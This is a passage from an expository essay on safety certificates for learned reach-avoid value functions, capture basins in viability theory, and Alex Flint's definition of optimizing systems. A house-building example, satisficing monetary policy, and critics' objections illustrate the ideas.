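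They also trained a network on failures alone, with no target. It marked every state as unsafe, although nearly a quarter of the test states were safe. Without a target, the only fixed value in the recursion is the 0 for failure, and nothing raises the other values.

### What a certificate covers

A learned value function has to be checked, like the networks trained on Zubov's equation. Hsu and colleagues counted the states from which a network predicted success but its own policy failed. The rate of these false successes was 7 to 8% for two simple cars, 20% for a simulated lunar lander, and 23% for a pursuit game between two cars. They therefore simulated the policy from the robot's current state before relying on it. This removes false successes if the simulator is accurate, but each simulation checks only one state.

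Li and colleagues use two methods to extend the check to every state in a neighbourhood and every disturbance within assumed bounds. The first uses a limit on how fast nearby runs can move apart. For example, if the distance between two runs grows by at most 1% per step without disturbances, then after 100 steps they are at most 2.7 times as far apart as they were at the start. In that case, if one simulated run succeeds with a margin of more than 0.27 metres throughout, every run that starts within 0.1 metres of it also succeeds. The second method uses convex optimisation. Li and colleagues also tested their learned policy on real drones, where it safely overtook another drone.

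A statistical certificate can cover a much larger set, but its guarantee is weaker. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, draw random states from the learned set, simulate a run from each, and count the failures. If 270 runs all succeed, they can conclude with 99.9999% confidence that at most 5% of the set leads to failure. To lower that limit to 0.5%, they need about 2,760 runs without a failure, or more if some fail.

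To allow for disturbances, they work out how far the robot could be pushed off course and require at least that much clearance in an undisturbed simulation. For their wheeled robot, that distance is about half a metre after 8 seconds. They also test sets of different sizes and keep the largest one that passes, making each test stricter to account for the number of attempts.

In 4,000 simulated maps with up to 11 obstacles, the robot never hit anything. It failed twice, both times because it didn't reach a safe region within 8 seconds. The disturbances in this test were random, which is easier than the worst case the certificate allows for. In a separate comparison on 20 maps, the certified sets lay entirely inside the true sets and covered about 78% of them. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray could check this because the robot has only three state variables, few enough for an exact solver to compute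 the true sets. They also trained their network on exact solutions, which would not be available for a robot with twelve state variables.

The 5% limit applies to the set as a whole and doesn't mean that each state has a 95% chance of success. The failing states may all lie in one corner of the set, and a robot that often works in that corner could fail most of the time.

In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) try to make the errors harmless for tasks that only involve avoiding obstacles. If a function never exceeds the clearance q, and satisfies a one-sided version of the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality at every state it marks as safe, then all of those states are safe. They train a network to mark as many states as possible while penalising it for breaking the inequality. In simulation, a car with three state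 variables almost never collided, and a quadrotor with ten collided much less often than with other methods. But the network may still break the inequality at states that never came up in training, so Jang and Xiao treat these conditions as a goal for training and do not claim that the trained network satisfies them.

All these guarantees also depend on the model of the robot and its surroundings. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray assume that the disturbances have a known bound and that obstacles do not move, so the guarantees do not cover a person who walks into the robot's path. They also require the sensor's range to be at least the distance the robot could travel in 8 seconds, about 8.2 metres, so that the robot has detected every obstacle it could hit.

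## Building a house: capture basins and the definition of an optimizing system

The engineers who train a robot choose its target and its limits. A tree grows to full size from a seed, a sapling or a stump, though nobody set that target for it. In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition that covers trees, robots and teams of builders. An *optimizing system* tends to move into a small target set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

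### Builders in a sealed chamber

In Flint's main example, a sealed chamber holds a team of builders, their food and beds, a power supply, building materials and a blueprint for a house. The builders have good reason to build the house. If nobody interferes, the chamber will eventually contain a house that matches the blueprint. If an intruder removes some walls at night, the builders replace them the next day and still finish the house.

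The target set consists of the arrangements of atoms in which the house stands as drawn. The basin of attraction consists of the arrangements with living builders and usable materials. The basin has an edge, because the house could not be built if an intruder burned all the timber. Flint says that a system "dies" when it crosses this edge.

Flint considers the whole chamber rather than asking which part of it is the optimizer. The builders seem to be the optimizer when they work with bricks, but a tree has no separate part that makes the rest grow. Flint compares systems in three respects. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how clearly the system divides into a part that acts and a part that it acts on. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make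 a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different valley floor.

A satellite in orbit is one of Flint's examples of a system that does not optimize. A small push moves it into a slightly different orbit, and nothing brings it back. (Flint also mentions a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop on which a system settles. The two remarks conflict, and the first is correct for a satellite without drag or thrusters.)

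One critic pointed out that whether something counts as an optimizing system depends on the target. Air resistance gradually brings a low satellite down, so the satellite is an optimizing system if the target is wreckage on the ground. The answer also depends on what is included in the system. A satellite with thrusters that correct its orbit is an optimizing system for that orbit, with air resistance as the disturbance, but if the target is wreckage, the disturbance is the thrusters.

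### How small is a small target?

Much of the debate about the definition concerned the sizes of the two sets. Flint wants the target to be smaller than the basin partly because of an example by Daniel Filan. A cap keeps water in a bottle, which is a small part of the room, but it would be absurd to call the cap an optimizer. By Flint's definition, the capped bottle is not an optimizing system, because the water only stays where it already was, and a molecule placed outside the bottle would not return.

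A critic replied that this result depends too much on how Flint draws the basin. Suppose a bottle in a sealed room has a special cap that lets water in but not out. If the basin includes every arrangement of water in the room, all the water eventually ends up in the bottle, and the bottle is an optimizing system. With an ordinary cap it is not, however large the basin. So the behaviour of the water determines whether the bottle is an optimizing system, and the relative size of the sets adds little.

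The size condition also excludes goals of preservation. Another critic imagined a machine whose only goal is to keep a chess position undisturbed for as long as possible, and which has no further goal once somebody disturbs it. Its basin is no larger than its target, so it doesn't count as an optimizing system, however well it protects the position. In viability theory, this goal is an ordinary case of staying in K, and the viability kernel describes it.

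It is also unclear how to measure the size of a set. A program that sets an 8-bit variable to zero moves 256 possible states into one. With a 64-bit variable it moves about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states into one, but it is no better at optimizing. Counting doesn't work for continuous states, because a short interval contains as many numbers as the whole line. Probability is an alternative, but if the size of a set is the chance that the system ends up there, a good optimizer has a very large target.

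The universe's tendency towards disorder is a test case for these measures. Nearly all of the universe's possible states are already disordered, so Flint classes it as at most an extremely weak optimizing system. The critic who proposed the special bottle cap concluded instead that a system which brings nearly everything into its target is a strong optimizer.

Several critics suggested replacing the target set with a utility function, which gives every state a score, and defining an optimizing system as one that tends to raise its score. This would cover goals that have no final state to reach, such as travelling as fast as possible. Flint agreed that a target set cannot handle such goals but objected that any behaviour raises the score under some utility function, so every system would qualify.

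A critic answered with the example of a rock in an otherwise empty universe. If somebody moves the rock, nothing happens afterwards, so only a constant score fits. Flint accepted this and compared a constant score to a target set that contains every state. Such a target is as large as the basin, so the degree of optimization is zero. Flint became more open to a version with scores, but that version would need a similar measure of how tightly the scores confine the system, which Flint did not have.

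Capture basins avoid the problem of size, because C always lies inside Capt(K, C) and the two sets may be equal. But someone has to specify K and C first, whereas Flint looks for the target in the system's behaviour.

Finding the basin from a system's behaviour takes care even in simple cases. One of Flint's example programs computes √2 by moving an estimate x downhill on the function (x² − 2)². Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can store. With a step size of 0.01, for example, each step replaces x with 1.08x − 0.04x³. If somebody changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it still converges to √2, but changing it to 6 sends it to −√2, and changing it to 8 makes the estimates grow without bound.

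### The house as a bounded purpose

Outside Flint's chamber, builders have to stay within a budget, finish by a certain date and obey the law. We can describe their task as a bounded purpose. The target C is the set of states in which the finished house matches the blueprint. The permitted region K contains the states in which the builder is not in debt, the building permit is valid, and nobody is working at height without scaffolding. There may also be a deadline T.

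We measure the remaining work in crew-weeks, where one crew-week is the work the crew does in an ordinary week. An ordinary week costs $10,000, including $2,000 for scaffolding. A week with overtime produces 1.5 crew-weeks of work and costs $18,000. The builder can also close the site at no cost.

With w crew-weeks of work left and no deadline, the builder needs $10,000w. With a deadline in T weeks, the task is impossible if w is more than 1.5T. Otherwise, the builder needs the larger of

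10w and 16w − 6T

thousand dollars. The second expression is the cost of ordinary weeks combined with just enough overtime to finish on time. For a house with 20 crew-weeks of work left, this gives the following amounts.

| Weeks until the deadline | Least money needed |
|---|---|
| 20 or more | $200,000 |
| 16 | $224,000 |
| 14 | $236,000 |
| 13⅓ | $240,000 |
| fewer than 13⅓ | no amount is enough |

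The permitted region excludes some ways of reaching the target. Suppose the builder has only $180,000 and no deadline. Without scaffolding, the work costs $8,000 a week, so the crew could finish the house for $160,000. The house may be identical to one that the crew built safely. If the target is a finished house, this starting state lies in the basin of attraction of a crew that works without scaffolding. But it is outside the capture basin, because the crew would have to enter a forbidden state or run out of money before finishing.

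K is a set of states, so it can include a limit on conduct only if the state shows whether the limit has been broken. An inspector can see whether somebody is on the roof without scaffolding, but today's arrangement of bricks doesn't show whether the builder bribed an official last month. To forbid bribery, we add a record to the state that changes permanently when the builder breaks the law, and we exclude from K every state where the record shows a violation. We handle deadlines similarly, by adding the countdown clock to the state.

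With a capture basin, the purpose is also complete as soon as the state enters C, just as a builder's job under an ordinary contract ends when the house is finished. For the chamber to remain an optimizing system, Flint's builders would have to replace the roof if a storm took it off a year later.

Flint does suggest a time limit, because every sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays, so strictly speaking no system would keep its tendency forever. The definition could require the tendency only up to some time T, which limits how long the system must keep behaving in a certain way. A builder's deadline is different because it is part of the task, so a house finished a day late is a failure.

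Finally, all successes count equally. A builder who finishes in week 14 for $236,000 fulfills the purpose as well as one who finishes in week 20 for $200,000, provided both meet the deadline. Flint's target set also treats its members alike, so the contrast here is more with a utility function than with a basin of attraction. But Flint allows exceptions, such as a person working to make money, where he notes that the target has no upper bound and there is always a higher balance to pursue. A basin of attraction can also describe a house that gets ever closer to completion without reaching it. For a bounded purpose, a house that is 99% finished does not yet count as a success, and once it is finished there is nothing left to improve.

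### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word *satisficing* for settling on an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Krawczyk and Kim (2009) argue in *Satisficing Solutions to a Monetary Policy Problem* that viability theory expresses this idea rigorously. They see little reason to look for a single optimal policy, because a central bank can reach the inflation or unemployment it wants in many ways. They use viability theory to derive rules for adjusting policy in a simple model of the economy.

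An example shows how limits can produce such a rule. Suppose inflation must stay at or below 3%, and each quarter it changes by −0.1 × (i − 4) percentage points, where i is the interest rate in per cent. The bank can change i by at most half a point per quarter. If i is 2 and the bank starts raising it now, inflation rises by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 points over the next three quarters and then stops. The bank can leave the rate alone while inflation is low, but it must start raising the rate by the time inflation reaches 2.7%. If it waits another quarter, inflation will reach at least 3.2%. Below 2.7%, the limits still leave the bank some choice of rate.

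Krawczyk and Sethi took the same approach for the Reserve Bank of New Zealand in *Satisficing solutions for New Zealand monetary policy* (2007). They say its advantages over optimization include greater robustness to shocks and model errors, and a better fit with goals that policymakers define only loosely. The second advantage is convincing, since "keep inflation low" is closer to a range than to a formula for weighing inflation against unemployment. But limits alone do not make a policy robust. A bank that waits until inflation is 2.7% before acting has no room for a shock, which might come from a foreign central bank that intends no harm to a small economy but pays no attention to it.

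A central bank's task has no end date, so the relevant set is a viability kernel. Building a house has a target as well as limits, and satisficing means accepting any permitted route to any finished house.

Simon's idea also concerned how people decide with limited time and knowledge. They set a standard and take the first option they find that meets it. Computing a capture basin can require far more knowledge. Doing so through a reach-avoid value function, for example, means solving an optimization problem at every state. A capture basin therefore matches Simon's standard of success but doesn't describe his method of search. A builder who finds one workable plan and follows it satisfices in Simon's sense without computing the basin.

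*Satisficing Revisited* (Goodrich, Stirling and Boer, 1999) instead treats satisficing as essentially a trade-off. Every way of making a decision has benefits and drawbacks, and one has to ask when a given way is justified. On this view, a builder could ask whether finishing four weeks early is worth an extra $24,000. The capture basin contains both plans, so it can't be used to choose between them. It also rules out some trades altogether, since no saving makes up for working without scaffolding. When people regard a limit as absolute, this is an advantage over a sum of rewards, in which a large enough gain outweighs a violation. But fixed limits misdescribe what people want if they would accept a small breach for a large benefit.

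### What a builder can do and what a builder does

A capture basin describes what is possible, while Flint's definition concerns what a system tends to do. For example, two builders might have identical sites, each with 20 crew-weeks of work left, $230,000 and no deadline. They have the same skills and options, so the capture basin is the same for both.

The first builder works only ordinary weeks and finishes after 20 weeks with $30,000 left. The second takes other jobs and keeps the site closed. This builder could start on any Monday, so the project never leaves the capture basin. But like the system that alternates between a and b on the eight-state graph, the second builder never reaches the target.

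If an intruder knocks down a wall, the first builder rebuilds it and finishes the house, as long as the money lasts. On the second site, the wall stays down. Only the first site, together with its builder, is an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

The best reply is to fix each builder's *policy*, a rule that determines what the builder does in every state. Then only one evolution starts from each state, and we can ask which evolutions succeed.

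| | First builder | Second builder |
|---|---|---|
| States from which the builder could finish | at least $10,000 per remaining crew-week | at least $10,000 per remaining crew-week |
| States from which the builder does finish | the same | only those already in C |

The second row gives the capture basin under the builder's own policy. When there are no limits and the target is a suitable neighbourhood of an attractor, this set is the basin of attraction, by the theorem from the damped spring example. A reader of Flint's proposal suggested a similar step, in which an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns the whole into an optimizing system with the right target. Here the site is the environment, and the first builder solves the task but the second does not.

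Comparing the two sets also shows how good a policy is. With 16 weeks until the deadline and $230,000, a builder can finish the house on time, but one who never works overtime will be late. This state is in the capture basin but not in the set of states from which that builder's policy succeeds.

A deadline also limits how long the second builder can delay work. Suppose this builder has $236,000 and 26 weeks, and resolves never to let the task become impossible. The site can then stay closed for 12 weeks. After that, the builder has to work all 14 remaining weeks, two of them at ordinary hours and 12 with overtime.

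This reply requires us to separate what the builder chooses from how the site responds, a division that Flint's definition avoids. For a tree, we can skip this step and treat its growth as a system without choices. But then there is no larger set of things the tree could have done, so we can no longer compare the two rows. Neither approach captures intention, even if the second builder sincerely plans each week to start the following Monday.

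### Finding a target in anything

For any behaviour, we can choose a target and limits afterwards that fit what happened. If we watch a system for an hour, let C be the state it ends in and let K be all the states it passed through, then its starting state belongs to Capt(K, C). Inferring purpose this way would imply that a landslide that buries a road has the purpose of burying it.

Flint's definition has a milder form of the same problem. Critics pointed out that the temperature of a metal bar becomes uniform from almost any starting distribution, and that a large black hole placed in a galaxy pulls in more and more matter. Flint accepted the black hole as an optimizing system and conceded that the definition is not yet a good account of agency.

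We therefore need a reason for choosing the sets that doesn't depend on the behaviour they are supposed to explain. For the house, we can take the sets from the blueprint, the contract and the building code, which the client, the builder and the authorities wrote before work began. We can also use Flint's idea of retargetability to test whether these documents guide the builder. If the same crew builds a different house when we replace the blueprint, the target was more than a description of what the crew happened to do.

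A similar test applies to limits. Suppose the price of scaffolding doubles, so that an ordinary week costs $12,000 and the remaining 20 crew-weeks cost $240,000. A builder with $230,000 can no longer finish the house safely. If safety was a limit, the builder stops or looks for more money. If scaffolding was only convenient at the old price, the builder carries on without it and spends $160,000. Before the price rose, the builder would have used scaffolding in either case.

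The reply is weaker for a tree, which has no contract. One biologist might choose a target based on what growing tall did for the tree's ancestors, but another might choose a different target. Another critic argued that which targets seem natural depends on what an observer has seen before, and that people then build systems around those categories, which makes them seem even more natural. The mathematics of capture basins can't settle these disputes because it takes K and C as given.

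### Storms and spoiled work

With 20 crew-weeks left and exactly $200,000, the builder can finish the house. But if a storm destroys one crew-week of work, the builder needs $210,000 and can't finish within the budget. Robustness to disturbances like this is central to Flint's definition of an optimizing system, but a state can be in a capture basin without it.

One critic argued that the words about disturbances in Flint's definition are redundant, because a push that leaves the system in its basin cannot stop it from reaching the target. This is true of a single push, but someone who takes down each day's work every night can keep the house from ever being finished without pushing the site out of the basin. With a capture basin, even a single push can cause failure. Success is still possible from any new state in the basin, but the builder must have a policy that succeeds from there. The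 push itself may also break a limit, for instance if the wall falls on somebody.

We can account for robustness by measuring how much destroyed work the builder could replace and still finish the house. At $10,000 per crew-week, a builder with $230,000 and 20 crew-weeks of work left has $30,000 to spare, enough to replace three crew-weeks. If there is a deadline, the builder also needs spare time. If work can go no faster than one crew-week per week and the deadline is 22 weeks away, the builder can replace only two crew-weeks.

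The other method is to state which disturbances may occur and require success against all of them. Suppose bad weather can spoil up to a tenth of each week's work, and the builder works at the ordinary pace until the house is finished. In the worst case, 20 crew-weeks of work take about 22.2 weeks and cost about $222,000. From any state with 20 crew-weeks of work left and at least that much money, every evolution under this policy reaches the target without leaving K, so the state is in the absorption basin.

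This answers the objection for disturbances that the model includes. Flint's definition also covers damage to the builders. If half the crew falls ill, the work slows, but a model whose state omits the crew's health will still predict one crew-week per week. Adding health to the state solves this problem, but somebody has to think of it in advance. Flint's question is more open, because one can disturb a real system in any way and see whether it recovers.

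### After the last day, and when the money runs short

The definition of a capture basin doesn't cover what happens after the target is reached, so the builder could finish the house on Friday and knock it down on Saturday. The limits also stop applying once the house is built, so the crew could take the scaffolding down unsafely.

This is often appropriate, because what the builder does next serves a different purpose with its own limits. If the client also cares about Saturday, the target C should reflect that, for example by requiring that the crew has taken down the scaffolding and handed over the keys. The limits then apply until that moment. If the house must stay standing, the builder should aim for the part of C where the system can remain, as the manager of a natural resource aims for a shelter.

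A builder with 20 crew-weeks and $190,000 left is outside the capture basin and cannot finish the house within the limits. The builder could borrow $10,000, agree with the client on a smaller house, work without scaffolding, or stop. Borrowing and working without scaffolding would each break a limit, while a smaller house would change the target. The capture basin doesn't rank these options. Under Flint's definition, a system outside its basin has lost its tendency to reach the target, which doesn't help the builder choose either.

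A partial reply is that a builder who can't finish the house within the limits can still close the site, stay out of debt and put nobody in danger. As long as the permit stays valid, this state is outside the capture basin but inside Viab(K, C), the set of states from which the system can stay in K forever or until it reaches C. Under the order of priority that the two sets give together, the builder finishes the house within the limits if possible, and otherwise stays within the limits without finishing it. So a builder who gives up on the house still has a reason not to send people onto the roof without scaffolding.

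If the permit expires and the law forbids leaving a half-built house, closing the site breaks a limit too. Somebody then has to decide how bad each violation would be, for example by assigning it a numerical penalty, as Martin does for the time a lake spends outside its desirable region.
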